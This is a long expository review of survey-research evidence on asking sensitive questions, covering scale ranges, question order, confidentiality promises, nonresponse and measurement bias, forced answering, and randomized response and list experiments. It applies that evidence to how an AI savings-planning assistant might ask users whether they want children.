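Ranges such as "5–9" let people avoid stating an exact number, which can reduce their worry about how they look to others. But people also use the ranges to guess what is normal. Tourangeau and Smith (1996) demonstrated this in *Asking Sensitive Questions* by randomly assigning 339 adults in Cook County, Illinois, to different versions of questions about how many opposite-sex partners they had had.

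One group entered a number, a second chose from a low scale (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, or 5 or more), and a third chose from a high scale (0, 1–4, 5–9, 10–49, 50–99, or 100 or more). People who picked a range then had to give the exact number, so Tourangeau and Smith could compare averages across all three groups.

| Period | Number only | Low scale | High scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year | 1.65 | 1.43 | 3.38 |
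| Past five years | 3.12 | 2.62 | 5.33 |
| Lifetime | 7.20 | 4.73 | 6.28 |

Respondents reported, on average, more than twice as many partners for the past year with the high scale as with the low one. Someone with four partners is near the top of the low scale but in the second-lowest category of the high scale. Respondents may take the middle of a scale as typical and adjust their answers towards it. People who can't remember exactly may also use the scale to estimate, so embarrassment may not be the only reason.

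The lifetime figures didn't follow the same pattern, and the differences between them were not clearly significant. In one of the self-administered modes, the high scale even produced the lowest lifetime figure, which Tourangeau and Smith could not explain. In another experiment, part of the long-running American General Social Survey in 1991, respondents reported an average of 1.24 partners in the past year when choosing from categories and 1.04 when writing a number. For the past five years, the averages were 3.10 and 2.43. Smith (2003), in *A Methodological Analysis of HIV Risk Behavior*, found that neither difference was significant. That survey's categories were less extreme than either of the scales used in Cook County, so offering categories may do little harm unless they give an odd impression of what is usual.

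The type of scale made less difference when an interviewer read out the questions. People answering on their own may rely more on the options they see, which complicates the case for having users tap an option in private. An assistant asking how many children a user wants could list "0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more", but this would put "0" at the extreme end and give undecided users no option to choose. It would do better to ask first whether the user wants children, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" equally prominent, and ask about numbers only if the plan needs them. Users also need a way to decline to answer, separate from "not sure".

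### Question order and context

Designers often leave sensitive questions until late, partly because people may fear that an honest answer will lead to more intrusive questions. Lindberg and colleagues tested this by moving the abortion questions to the end for half their respondents and telling them these were the last questions. In both groups, 16% reported an abortion.

Designers can also use earlier questions to signal that an answer is acceptable. Before asking people how many sexual partners they had had, Tourangeau and Smith asked whether they agreed with statements about sex. Some people saw permissive statements, such as one saying that it is natural for people who are dating to become sexual partners, while others saw restrictive ones, such as one calling casual sex unwise. Tourangeau and Smith expected the permissive statements to help women admit to more partners and the restrictive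 ones to help men admit to fewer.

Instead, people reported an average of 2.95 partners over five years after the permissive statements and 4.24 after the restrictive ones. This reversal came mainly from women and was significant only for the five-year period. Only about 58% of respondents agreed with the permissive statements, compared with 78% for the restrictive ones, so the attempt to sound accepting may have gone too far for many of them. An assistant that opens with enthusiasm for childfree living could provoke a similar reaction, even in a user who wants no children but dislikes the label "childfree."

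The restrictive statements also seem to have made people more guarded. Among those who reported at least eight lifetime partners, 69% gave a multiple of five after the restrictive statements, compared with 42% after the permissive ones. Tourangeau and Smith suggest that people may give round numbers to hedge. Only 66 people reported that many partners, so this evidence is weak.

Asking related questions together can make answers agree without making them more accurate. The 1989 General Social Survey placed its questions about frequency of sex and number of partners next to each other for a random half of respondents and far apart for the rest. The share reporting no partners was almost the same in both groups (21.7% and 22.4%), but people's answers to the two questions agreed 98.1% of the time when the questions were adjacent and 95.2% when they were apart. A user who has just told an assistant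 that family matters to them may feel obliged to say they want children, so consistency between those two replies would be weak evidence that the second is sincere.

### Asking about other people

A third-person question asks what friends or people in general do or want. Designers use it mainly to protect respondents' self-image, on the theory that respondents will project their own position onto others without having to acknowledge it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite work by Fisher (1993) in which such questions often produced higher estimates of sensitive behaviour. They also cite Galesic and colleagues (2018), who found that asking people how their social circles intended to vote led to more accurate election predictions.

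These results are about groups. People misjudge their peers, especially when everyone hides the same opinion, and a varied circle of friends is hard to summarize. A user who says "most of my friends want kids" may be describing the friends accurately, in which case an assistant learns nothing about the user. An assistant that treats the remark as a disguised confession is guessing the user's preference while appearing to ask about it. Questions about others also don't reliably work as a warm-up. In the abortion experiment, asking about friends and relatives first did not increase reporting.

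Developers could still use a version of the method to check whether a topic needs special care. In two earlier studies, Leonardo Bursztyn and other co-authors asked some participants to guess how much others would say they agreed with a policy, and asked different participants to guess how much others would truly agree. A large gap between the two sets of guesses suggests that people expect others to hide their views. A developer could ask the same questions about wanting children before deciding how much effort to put into protecting the answer.

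### Why reassurance can raise suspicion

Someone who believes a promise of confidentiality has less reason to fear material harm or damage to their social image, whether from an employer, a parent or a stranger. Some studies find that such promises help. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when assured of anonymity. Smith cites earlier research in which stronger promises reduced the number of people who skipped questions about sexual behaviour.

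In other studies, however, people were less willing to complete a questionnaire after an assurance of confidentiality than without one. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) cites two examples, by Frey (1986) and by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992). A promise may remind people of a danger they hadn't considered. If an assistant asks about income and housing without comment and then adds a privacy notice to the question about children, the user may well wonder who would want to know. A promise is also weak evidence that the answers are safe, since a company that intended to misuse them would make the same one.

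A promise might help people who are already worried but unsettle people who aren't. Someone asked about tax evasion has probably thought of the tax office before reading the promise, while a user making a savings plan may not have thought about privacy at all. This would explain why the findings differ, but none of these studies tests it directly.

Giving a reason for the question doesn't clearly work better than simply promising confidentiality. In 1988, the General Social Survey introduced its questions on sexual behaviour to half the respondents with a simple promise of confidentiality. The other half read an introduction that linked the questions to AIDS and urged them to be frank. Smith found no significant differences in the behaviour the two groups reported, though he notes that the appeal might have encouraged some people and put off as many others.

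An assistant could keep its reassurance short and specific, such as "I'll use this only for your savings plan", if that is true. It could also explain its questions about income, health and children in the same way, so that none stands out as dangerous.

### More disclosure without more safety

John and colleagues tested in four experiments whether people reveal more in response to cues that have little to do with their actual risk. They argue that people are often unsure how much privacy they want, so they take hints from the setting. A passenger may confide in a stranger on a plane because nothing about the conversation makes them think about privacy.

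The first experiment tested indirect questions. On a *New York Times* columnist's blog, 890 readers took a survey called "Test Your Ethics" about 16 behaviours, nine of them intrusive to ask about. One random group rated how unethical each behaviour was and also answered yes or no to having done it. The other group rated each behaviour on one of two scales, the first beginning "If you have EVER done this behavior" and the second for people who never had. Choosing a scale revealed the same information as a yes or no, but the admission seemed incidental.

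On average, people admitted to 19% of the intrusive behaviours when asked directly and 24% when asked indirectly. With indirect questions, admissions of cheating on a tax return rose from 13% to 22%, and admissions of lying about income rose from 29% to 41%. The format made no significant difference for tame behaviours such as littering. Most respondents were not anonymous, since 88% gave an email address.

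The other experiments varied how professional a website looked. In the second, 200 people at Carnegie Mellon University answered 15 intrusive questions on laptops. Some saw the university's crest and a formal title, some saw a plain page, and some saw "How BAD Are U???" in red with a cartoon devil. All had read that university researchers were running the survey. Participants admitted to 17% of the behaviours on the formal site, 21% on the plain one and 28% on the devil site. Yet John and colleagues also showed the formal and devil sites to 30 other students, who rated the devil site as much less secure.

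The third experiment, with 180 students, tested whether the joke site had merely made bad behaviour seem cool. It hadn't, but students found the questions slightly less intrusive there and admitted to 33% of the intrusive behaviours, compared with 26% on the professional site.

In the fourth experiment, John and colleagues first gave 769 people a task about either endangered fish or phishing, the use of fake emails to steal personal information. After the fish task, admissions were again higher on the unprofessional site (33% against 29%), but the gap was much smaller than the 11 points found in the second experiment, which used the same questions. After the phishing task, admissions did not differ between the sites.

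John and colleagues could not check whether the extra admissions were true. In the second experiment, people on the devil site reported less temptation to deny things they had done and no more temptation to invent things they hadn't. This is some evidence that they answered more honestly, but it relies on self-reports from people whose honesty is in question.

Even if every extra admission was true, the people who made them were no safer, because the same researchers collected the answers whichever page people saw. An assistant that uses jokes, emoji and a casual tone might likewise learn more about its users without protecting them any better, so a higher disclosure rate is a poor measure of good design. John and colleagues point out that lowering people's guard could benefit those who worry too much. But the user who might lose a house deposit has good reason to worry, and could answer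 a playful question in a way they later regret.

In the fourth experiment, thinking about phishing removed the influence of the website's appearance but did not significantly reduce admissions overall. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who want to be open about privacy, since reminding users about it need not stop them from answering.

### Four ways to ask about children

The four versions below illustrate some of the ways the assistant making the twenty-year plan could word its question. The likely errors are predictions from the evidence above, not experimental results.

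| Version | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "Do you want children?" | A user who is hiding a decision gives the family's usual answer, and an undecided user picks yes or no to be helpful. |
| Normalizing | "Some people want children, some don't and some aren't sure. What about you?" | A user who is hiding a decision chooses "not sure" as a polite refuge. Others may wonder why the question needs an introduction. |
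| Presuming | "How many children are you planning to have?" | Users who want none or haven't decided give a small number, and the plan includes costs they don't expect. |
| Limited to the task | "Should this plan include the cost of raising children? I can include it, leave it out or show both." | A user includes the cost to be cautious or because a parent will see the plan. The assistant may mistake the choice for a wish. |

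The presuming version is the worst for this purpose because its errors mostly run in one direction and look like precise information. "When did you decide not to have children?" would be just as bad, with errors mostly in the opposite direction. The normalizing version is probably a little better than the blunt one, but the mixed results for forgiving wording give no reason to expect a large improvement.

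The version limited to the task is most likely to produce a usable plan. It lets users leave out school fees without saying whether they want children, and undecided users can compare both budgets before deciding. However, the answer doesn't show whether a user wants children. Someone might leave out the fees because they already have savings for them or want to see the cheapest plan first. The assistant should therefore record "leave child-related costs out of this plan" rather than "does not want children".

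Asking "Shall I leave out the cost of children?" could nudge users to say yes, and so could asking "Shall I include it?" Developers could test for this by reversing the wording or changing the order of the options for random groups of users. If the choices change, some users are responding to the wording or order rather than their own wishes. Even consistent answers may not reveal what users want, because someone determined to say "maybe one day" could say it to every version.

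## Refusals, false answers and the effect of pressing people

A user who doesn't want to discuss children may decline to answer, leaving a gap in the twenty-year plan. An assistant might try to fill the gap by asking again, stressing how much the answer matters, or refusing to continue without one. Survey researchers have tried similar methods, including payments, reminders and compulsory questions. These often produce more answers, but some of the extra answers are false.

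### Two biases that add up

People can go missing from a survey by not taking part at all, which researchers call unit nonresponse, or by skipping particular questions (item nonresponse). Both distort a group's results if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Nonresponse bias is the true rate among people who answered minus the true rate among everyone asked. Measurement bias is the rate that people reported minus the true rate among those same people. The total is the sum of the two:

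total bias = nonresponse bias + measurement bias = reported rate − true rate among everyone asked

Persuading people to answer can reduce the bias from refusals but increase the bias from false answers. Suppose that 20 of an assistant's 100 users don't want children, eight of those 20 decline to say so, and everyone else answers honestly. Of the 92 answers, 12 (13%) are "no", which is 7 points too low. The assistant then presses the eight, and two admit that they don't want children while six say "maybe one day". The reported rate rises to 14%, which is still 6 points too low. Six users' plans now contain a false answer instead of a blank, and the developer can't tell which answers are false, though it could see which were blank.

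Reducing both biases can make the total bias larger when they have opposite signs. For example, biases of −8 and +7 points add up to −1, while smaller biases of −6 and +2 add up to −4. In *Following up with nonrespondents via mode switch and shortened questionnaire*, Sakshaug and Eckman (2017) found this pattern for some estimates when they added late respondents to an economic survey, and called it paradoxical.

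### Paying non-voters to take part

In *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents*, Tourangeau, Groves and Redline (2010) examined whether people who avoid a survey would also answer it less accurately. They chose voting because non-voters are less likely to take part in surveys and often falsely say they voted. They sampled registered voters in Maryland, where records showed who had voted in 2006. They varied whether people received $5, whether the survey came by telephone or mail, and whether the invitation said it was about politics or health.

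The percentages below come from *How Errors Cumulate*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Tourangeau, 2018). Some of the biases printed on his slides, including those for telephone and mail, don't match the percentages beside them, so the last three columns here are differences between the percentages.

| Group | Sample: voted | Respondents: voted | Respondents: said they voted | Nonresponse bias | Measurement bias | Total bias |
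|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43.7% | 57.0% | 76.0% | 13.3 | 19.0 | 32.3 |
| $5 | 43.4% | 54.8% | 75.9% | 11.4 | 21.1 | 32.5 |
| No payment | 44.0% | 61.0% | 76.0% | 17.0 | 15.0 | 32.0 |
| Telephone | 43.2% | 57.4% | 79.4% | 14.2 | 22.0 | 36.2 |
| Mail | 43.9% | 56.7% | 73.8% | 12.8 | 17.1 | 29.9 |
| "Politics" | 42.6% | 58.5% | 77.4% | 15.9 | 18.9 | 34.8 |
| "Health" | 44.7% | 55.5% | 74.6% | 10.8 | 19.1 | 29.9 |

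About 44% of the people in the sample had voted. Among those who took part in the survey, 57.0% had voted but 76.0% said they had. The survey therefore overstated turnout by about 32 points, of which about 13 arose because voters were more likely to take part and the other 19 because people gave false answers.

The $5 payment raised the response rate from 23% to 44%. The percentages imply that participation rose from about 16% to 35% among non-voters and from 32% to 55% among voters. Because participation rose proportionally more among non-voters, the people who answered were more like the full sample, and nonresponse bias fell from 17.0 to 11.4 points. But measurement bias rose from 15.0 to 21.1 points, so total bias hardly changed, and the survey would have reported turnout of 76% with or without the payment.

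The payment might have made people less honest, or it might have brought in more people with something to hide. Medway (2012), in *Beyond Response Rates*, notes that the payment's effect on false reports in this experiment was not statistically significant. She ran a similar experiment by mail, again with registered voters in Maryland, and checked what people said about three elections. The response rate was 41% among the 1,100 people she sent $5 and 20% among the 2,800 she sent no money.

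| Election | Payment | Nonresponse bias | Measurement bias | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $5 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| 2010 | None | 21.2 | 9.2 | 30.4 |
| 2008 | $5 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 26.9 |
| 2008 | None | 18.3 | 14.0 | 32.3 |
| 2004 | $5 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 21.2 |
| 2004 | None | 14.5 | 10.3 | 24.8 |

The pattern was the same for all three elections, but only the fall in nonresponse bias for 2004 was statistically significant. Non-voters gave false answers about as often with the payment as without it (46% and 49% for the 2004 election). The larger share of non-voters in the paid group accounts for nearly all of the rise in measurement bias for 2008 and 2004, but less than half of it for 2010. So the payment seems to have affected bias mainly by changing who answered.

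Total bias was also 3 to 5 points lower with the payment, because more than half of the non-voters who took part told the truth. Persuasion is therefore reasonable for a researcher estimating turnout, but it is less useful to an assistant, which would gain some true answers and some false ones that it couldn't tell apart.

### Privacy can cost answers

In the alumni study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, graduates answered more accurately on the web than to an interviewer. But the researchers first reached graduates by telephone, and some of those assigned to switch to the web or the automated telephone system never did. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* shows that the bias from losing these people sometimes offset the gain in accuracy.

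Measurement error was generally a larger problem than nonresponse for things graduates would rather hide, and the reverse was true for neutral facts and things to be proud of. A more private format is therefore most likely to be worth losing some answers when an honest answer would be embarrassing. An assistant can lose fewer answers by showing the private question inside the conversation rather than sending the user to a separate page or app.

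### Reluctant people are not dishonest about everything

Outside the voting experiments, there is only weak evidence that people who are hard to persuade are unreliable. In *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020) analysed four sets of survey data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany. The surveys included filter questions, such as whether someone had bought clothes recently, and a "yes" led to further questions. Some respondents answered all the filter questions first. Others got the follow-ups immediately after each "yes", so they could learn to say "no" to finish sooner.

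Comparing the two groups shows how often people falsely said "no" to save effort. Bach and colleagues expected this to be more common among the people least likely to take part, but found only limited evidence that it was. The questions were mostly harmless, so their result is about saving effort more than embarrassment. *A note on mechanisms leading to lower data quality* (Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann, 2014) did find larger errors among people who were harder to recruit for a German employment survey. This was mainly because these people belonged to groups with larger errors anyway and had to remember events from longer ago, and lack of motivation explained little of the difference.

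Tourangeau considers the case for a link between refusals and false answers much stronger when the reason is social desirability, because people with an embarrassing answer are less likely to respond and more likely to misreport if they do. This suggests that reluctance reflects the particular question more than the person's general honesty. A user's refusal to discuss children is not a good reason for the assistant to doubt what they said about their savings.

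Developers also can't rely on false answers looking suspicious. A project at the IAB, a German employment research institute, compared survey answers with official records. Errors were larger among people who were harder to reach or less likely to respond, but the usual quality indicators within the survey data were no different for these people.

### Making an answer compulsory

Online forms often block the next page until the user answers every question, because designers want to avoid missing data. An assistant does much the same if it won't produce a plan until the user says whether they want children.

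Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, tested forced answering with 625 students from two German universities. The students answered about 100 questions on relationships and sex, including some about masturbation and sexually transmitted diseases. One randomly assigned group could skip questions, although the instructions didn't mention it. A second had to answer every question. A third also had to select a response to every question, but could choose "prefer not to answer" or a similar option.

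| Outcome | Free to skip | Forced to answer | Forced, with an option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Admitted some dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

Dropout did not differ significantly between students who were forced to answer and students who were free to skip. Décieux and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forced answering drives people away, because 35% of the 80 students whom the survey stopped from skipping a question later quit. But those 80 were not chosen at random; they had already shown reluctance by trying to skip. They made up about 28 of the 29 students who quit the forced version, but about 30 of the 219 students who were free to skip also quit, so many of the 80 might have left anyway.

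Other studies disagree about whether forced answering increases dropout. Décieux and colleagues cite one by Stieger and colleagues (2007) in which 64.1% of people quit with forced answering and 18.6% without it. They also cite Albaum and colleagues (2010), who found no effect, and suggest that the survey panel members in that study stayed because they earned rewards for finishing. A later experiment, *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2020), found that forced answering increased dropout and made people write shorter answers to open questions. It also increased reactance, the irritation people feel when something restricts their freedom, and the analysis suggests that reactance helped cause the other effects.

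People using AI assistants may behave more like the panel members. Someone who has spent an hour on a savings plan has a reason to finish it, so a compulsory question might not drive them away, but they might type whatever gets them to the next step. A low dropout rate would then be poor evidence that the question had done no harm.

The students' own reports are a weak measure of dishonesty, because they depend on students admitting it and because students who quit never reached the question. The differences between the three groups were statistically significant overall, but the gap between the forced group and the group free to skip was small enough to be due to chance. Students who could see an option to decline reported the least dishonesty, so being able to skip may not help much if people don't know they can.

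### An explicit option to decline

"Prefer not to say" gives people an alternative to lying, but it also makes declining easier for people who would otherwise have answered. In the German experiment, students with this option left an average of 1.7 questions unanswered, compared with 1.3 for those who were free to skip, a small difference in a survey of about 100 questions. Décieux and colleagues think the option is worth including because it seems to remove the harm from forced answering.

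Albaum and colleagues, however, warned that the option can undo the benefits of forced answering. Roster and colleagues (2014) found that it affected neither dropout nor the number of missing answers. According to Décieux and colleagues, de Leeuw and colleagues found that offering it increased missing data and often made answers less reliable, and that a polite follow-up after a skipped question got the most answers.

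Some of this disagreement may come from confusing "I don't know" with "prefer not to say". The title of the study by de Leeuw and colleagues refers to "do-not-know" answers, and another researcher who cites it describes the option as "I don't know". People can choose "I don't know" to avoid thinking, whereas "prefer not to say" is for people who know the answer but want to keep it private. If an assistant asked about children and offered only one of these options, either undecided users or private ones would have no truthful reply.

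People don't seem to overuse a "prefer not to respond" option when a survey offers one. Miller and Bacigalupa Albaum (2025), in *'I Prefer Not to Respond' Survey Responses*, examined a survey of about 240,000 American students that included the option in five questions about their backgrounds. The share choosing it ranged from 1.9% for gender identity to 4.8% for disability. Across the five questions, 88.6% of students never chose it and 0.2% always did, so few were declining out of habit.

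Students who declined more questions tended to feel slightly less satisfied and less at home at their university, but the relationships were weak. Miller and Bacigalupa Albaum also read comments from 466 students who had declined four or five of the questions. Most didn't say why they had declined. Four objected to questions about background, 17 were hostile to diversity programmes, and others distrusted their university, while some praised their professors. The survey wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't show whether the option to decline made the other answers more honest. Students might also use the option more often for questions about sex or drugs.

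### One polite follow-up

People also skip questions by accident, and a reminder can help them. *The Effects of Interactive Requests* (Ghassim, 2025) tested one in an online survey of 32,319 people in ten countries, including Kenya, Indonesia, France and South Korea. When people in a random half of the sample tried to leave a page without answering, they saw a message asking whether they wanted to answer the question. They could still skip it.

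The message reduced missing answers by 19% to 22% on four of the six questions. Few people skipped questions even without the message (the median rate was 2.7%), so the reductions amounted to 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The reductions were generally larger, up to 47%, among people who had no "I don't know" option. The message made no significant difference to a question about whether people, including immigrants, should follow cultural norms. Ghassim suggests this may be because the question was more sensitive than the others.

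Ghassim found no loss of answer quality and recommends such messages. But he could check quality on only one question, which asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The share of correct answers was about the same with and without the message. People have little reason to lie about the location of a headquarters, so the result doesn't show that prompted answers to sensitive questions are honest. Ghassim also cites Zhang and Conrad's (2018) warning that prompts could strengthen social desirability bias.

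He describes several ways a follow-up might work. It could remind people of a question they overlooked, persuade them that their answer matters, tell them that skipping is unwelcome, make them feel watched, or make skipping take longer than answering. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for a sensitive question. A reminder does no harm to a user who missed the question, but a user who skipped it on purpose could say "maybe one day" because they feel watched.

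An assistant can mostly avoid the problem by following up only when it doesn't know whether the user meant to skip. If a user answers three questions and ignores the fourth, the assistant could say, "You didn't mention children. Should I include those costs, leave them out or show both? You can also skip this." If the user chose "prefer not to say", there is nothing to clarify. Ghassim similarly didn't prompt people who chose "I don't know", because offering that option had signalled that it was acceptable.

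### What a refusal tells an assistant

Some people decline to say whether they want children because they have something to hide, but a refusal is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Suppose that 20% of users want no children, close to Neal and Neal's estimate for American adults, and that 10% of them decline the question, compared with 3% of everyone else. Users who want no children are then more than three times as likely to decline, but they make up only about 45% of those who do, because the other group is four times as large.

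In the Maryland experiment, for example, non-voters made up about 56% of the sample and, going by the percentages, about 63% of the people who didn't take part. Assuming that everyone who didn't take part was a non-voter would have been wrong for more than a third of them. The comparison with refusals is loose, because many of these people probably never deliberately refused. But the researchers had chosen the topic because they expected non-voters to stay away, and even then, not taking part revealed little about whether any one person had voted.

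A refusal shows that the user doesn't want to discuss the topic here and now. The reason might be a decision they want to keep private, a painful medical history, a dislike of personal questions, or a partner sitting nearby. Whatever the reason, the assistant can accept the refusal without comment, record it as "declined to say" rather than "not sure" or "not asked", and continue with the rest of the plan. If one part depends on the answer, the assistant can leave that part open or show the costs with and without children. Removing the school fees without saying so would treat the refusal as a "no" and reveal that guess to anyone who read the plan.

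With this approach, some users who would have told the truth if asked once more will get less precise plans. But the assistant can show two budgets when an answer is missing, whereas a false answer gives it no reason to show the second. Developers should therefore be careful about judging an assistant by the share of its questions that users answer, since a false "maybe one day" raises that share as much as a true one.

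When many users are asked the same questions, developers can learn about the questions from how often people refuse to answer them. *Achieving proportional representation in a reproductive health survey through social media* describes an online survey that 11,578 people completed. Most of the key questions had skip rates below 1%, but 14% of respondents skipped one about satisfaction with their sex life and 11% skipped one about when they last had vaginal intercourse. Some may have felt that the questions didn't apply to them, but developers can still use a jump like this to identify questions to reword or drop.

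A preference-learning system should keep refusals as a separate category instead of guessing what they mean or deleting them. If 15% of users say they want no children and 5% decline to answer, the true share is between 15% and 20%, as long as the other answers are honest. Deleting the refusals would give a single figure of 15.8%, which assumes that people who decline are like everyone else. Pressing those people to answer might also produce a single figure, but it would be based on an unknown number of false answers.

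## Randomized response and other ways to hide an individual's answer

A user who would refuse to answer a direct question, or lie, might answer honestly if nobody could learn their true answer from the reply. Several survey methods try to make this possible by mixing chance or unrelated facts into each reply. Researchers can then estimate how common something is in a group without learning whom it applies to. In social reference theory, these methods try to weaken the respondent's belief that someone can infer their answer.

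These methods work only if people follow some rather odd instructions, and many survey respondents don't.

### Warner's method

Warner introduced the idea in 1965 in *Randomized Response*, which proposed giving each respondent a spinner marked with two groups, A and B. Respondents spin it where the interviewer can't see and say only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know which group the answer refers to.

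Warner also described a version that is mathematically the same and easier to follow. The spinner tells each person either to answer truthfully or to give the opposite answer. Suppose a developer asks users "Is it true that you want no children?" and the spinner says "truth" with probability p. If q is the true share of users who want no children, "yes" answers come from two sources:

- users who want no children and whose spinner says "truth", who make up pq of the total
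- all other users whose spinner says "opposite", who make up (1 − p)(1 − q)

Adding these gives the share of "yes" answers the developer should expect:

share of yes = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

The developer knows p and can count the "yes" answers, so the only unknown is q:

estimate of q = (share of yes − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 1, this is an ordinary direct question. If p is 0.5, the denominator is zero and no estimate is possible, because the answers are pure chance. Warner said that p determines how the interviewer and the respondent share the burden of cooperating. As p falls towards 0.5, respondents reveal less and the researcher has to interview more people.

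With p = 0.75 and q = 0.10, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30. Working backwards, (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 gives 0.10, the true rate. In a real sample, the share of "yes" answers will differ a little from 30% by chance, and dividing by 0.5 doubles any such error. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = q(1 − q)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty from asking n people instead of everyone, and the second is what the spinner adds. For 1,000 users, the terms are 0.00009 and 0.00075, so the spinner causes most of the uncertainty. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of a chance error, is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.95 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

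To match that precision, the developer would need about 9,300 users instead of 1,000. In a less extreme example, Warner calculated that for a trait half the population has, a spinner with p = 0.75 requires about 400 people to match the precision of asking 100 directly. Rare traits require a proportionally larger increase in sample size because the spinner adds the same amount of noise however common the trait is, while the ordinary sampling error is smaller.

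### Trading bias for variance

The extra noise from randomized response is worth accepting only if direct answers are biased enough. Statisticians often compare methods by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Direct questions can produce estimates with a small variance but a large bias. Randomized response removes that bias if everyone follows the instructions, but it increases the variance.

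In the example with 1,000 users, the two methods have the same mean squared error when about 28% of the users who want no children would hide it from a direct question, which would then give an estimate of 7.2% instead of 10%. If fewer would hide it, the direct question has the smaller error despite its bias. With 10,000 users, the two methods are equal when only about 9% would hide it, because a larger sample reduces variance but not bias.

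The choice of p matters as much as the amount of lying. Warner considered a trait that 60% of people have, which one in ten of them deny when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents, randomized response with p = 0.7 had a mean squared error 60% lower than direct questioning, but with p = 0.6 the error was 62% higher. All these comparisons assume that everyone tells the truth under randomized response, so Warner called the advantages "potential" and left it to later experiments to measure how far people would cooperate.

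### Forced answers, paired questions and lists

Most later researchers replaced the spinner with something simpler. In the forced-response version, chance decides whether someone answers truthfully or gives an automatic reply. For instance, each user might toss a coin, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and say "yes" if it lands tails. About half the answers are then automatic, and the developer subtracts them:

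estimate of q = (share of yes − 0.5) / 0.5

Because the coin only produces automatic "yes" answers, a "no" must be truthful. Designers can add some automatic "no" answers to make both replies ambiguous. A close variant, the unrelated-question method, uses chance to send some respondents to a harmless question, such as whether their mother was born in an even-numbered month, so nobody has to give an automatic answer.

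The crosswise model uses two questions and no coin. A user might see "Was your mother born in January, February or March?" and "Is it true that you want no children?" The user reports only whether the two answers are the same (both "yes" or both "no") or different. If about a quarter of mothers were born in those months, the developer can estimate the share of users who want no children:

estimate of q = (share of same + 0.25 − 1) / (2 × 0.25 − 1)

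*Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2011) points out that this is formally identical to Warner's method, with the mother's birthday in place of the spinner. Supporters of the birthday version argue that it is easier to understand, that it never forces anyone to say something false, and that neither answer is obviously the safe one.

List experiments hide the sensitive answer inside a count. Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. One randomly chosen group heard four statements about the campaign, such as that politicians had put up posters in their area, and said how many were true of them. Another group heard the same four plus a fifth, that they had voted for a party or politician because of a gift of money. If the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.2, the fifth statement would be true of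 about 20% of people.

In the actual survey, the list produced a clearly higher estimate than a direct question of how many people had voted because of money. The two methods gave similar estimates of how many had received money. People may have been more embarrassed to say that money had influenced their voting than that they had received it.

The count doesn't protect everyone. Someone who says that all five statements are true has revealed that the sensitive one is true, and someone who says none are true has denied it. Researchers therefore try to include both common and rare items, so that few people answer five or zero.

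Lists are also very imprecise. Only half the respondents see the sensitive item, and the harmless items add variation of their own. If V is the variance in the number of harmless items that apply to people, and C is the covariance between that number and the sensitive trait, the variance for N people split into two equal groups is:

variance = (q(1 − q) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1)

Blair and colleagues used the average values from past studies, V = 0.75 and C = 0.025, and assumed a true rate of 50%. With 2,000 people, the standard error was 4.09 points for a list and 1.10 points for a direct question with a 10-point bias. The list's variance was therefore about 14 times as large, so a list would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. The harmless items alone caused about 90% of the list's variance.

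The table compares the methods for 1,000 people and a true rate of 10%, assuming everyone follows the instructions. The figures come from the formulas above.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.95 |
| Warner's spinner, p = 0.75 | 2.9 |
| Crosswise model, birthday in a quarter of the year | 2.9 |
| Forced response, coin toss | 3.1 |
| List experiment, average harmless items | 5.7 |

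Blair and colleagues calculated that, in a survey of 1,000 people, a list experiment gets closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.5 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 4 points. Many of the biases they found were near or below these levels, so a direct question would often have been the better choice.

Comparing groups is harder still. With 2,000 people, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 points. A developer probably couldn't use an experiment of this size to find out whether younger users are more likely than older ones to want no children.

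Some designs waste less information. In a double list experiment, everyone sees two lists of harmless items and the sensitive item appears in one of them, which roughly halves the variance. In another design, researchers ask the question directly and use the list only for people who say "no", which reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in the studies that used it.

### Do people follow the instructions?

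The main evidence for randomized response is *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004). It combined six studies in which researchers knew each person's true answer. On average, 38% of answers were incorrect under randomized response and 49% under other methods, so randomized response seemed to reduce incorrect answers, but most of them remained.

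The advantage is less certain than it looks from these two figures. The averages for the other methods were 42% for face-to-face interviews, 46% for telephone interviews, 47% for paper questionnaires and 62% for computer interviews. The 49% is a simple average of these four, and the computer figure comes from a single study. Randomized response was only 4 points better than face-to-face interviews, and both averages had standard errors of about 10 points. In the five studies that included both methods, randomized response did worse in two.

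Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also examined 32 studies that compared methods when the true answers were unknown. Randomized response gave the apparently better result, usually meaning a higher estimate of something embarrassing, for about three-quarters of the 226 questions. Its advantage grew with the sensitivity of the topic.

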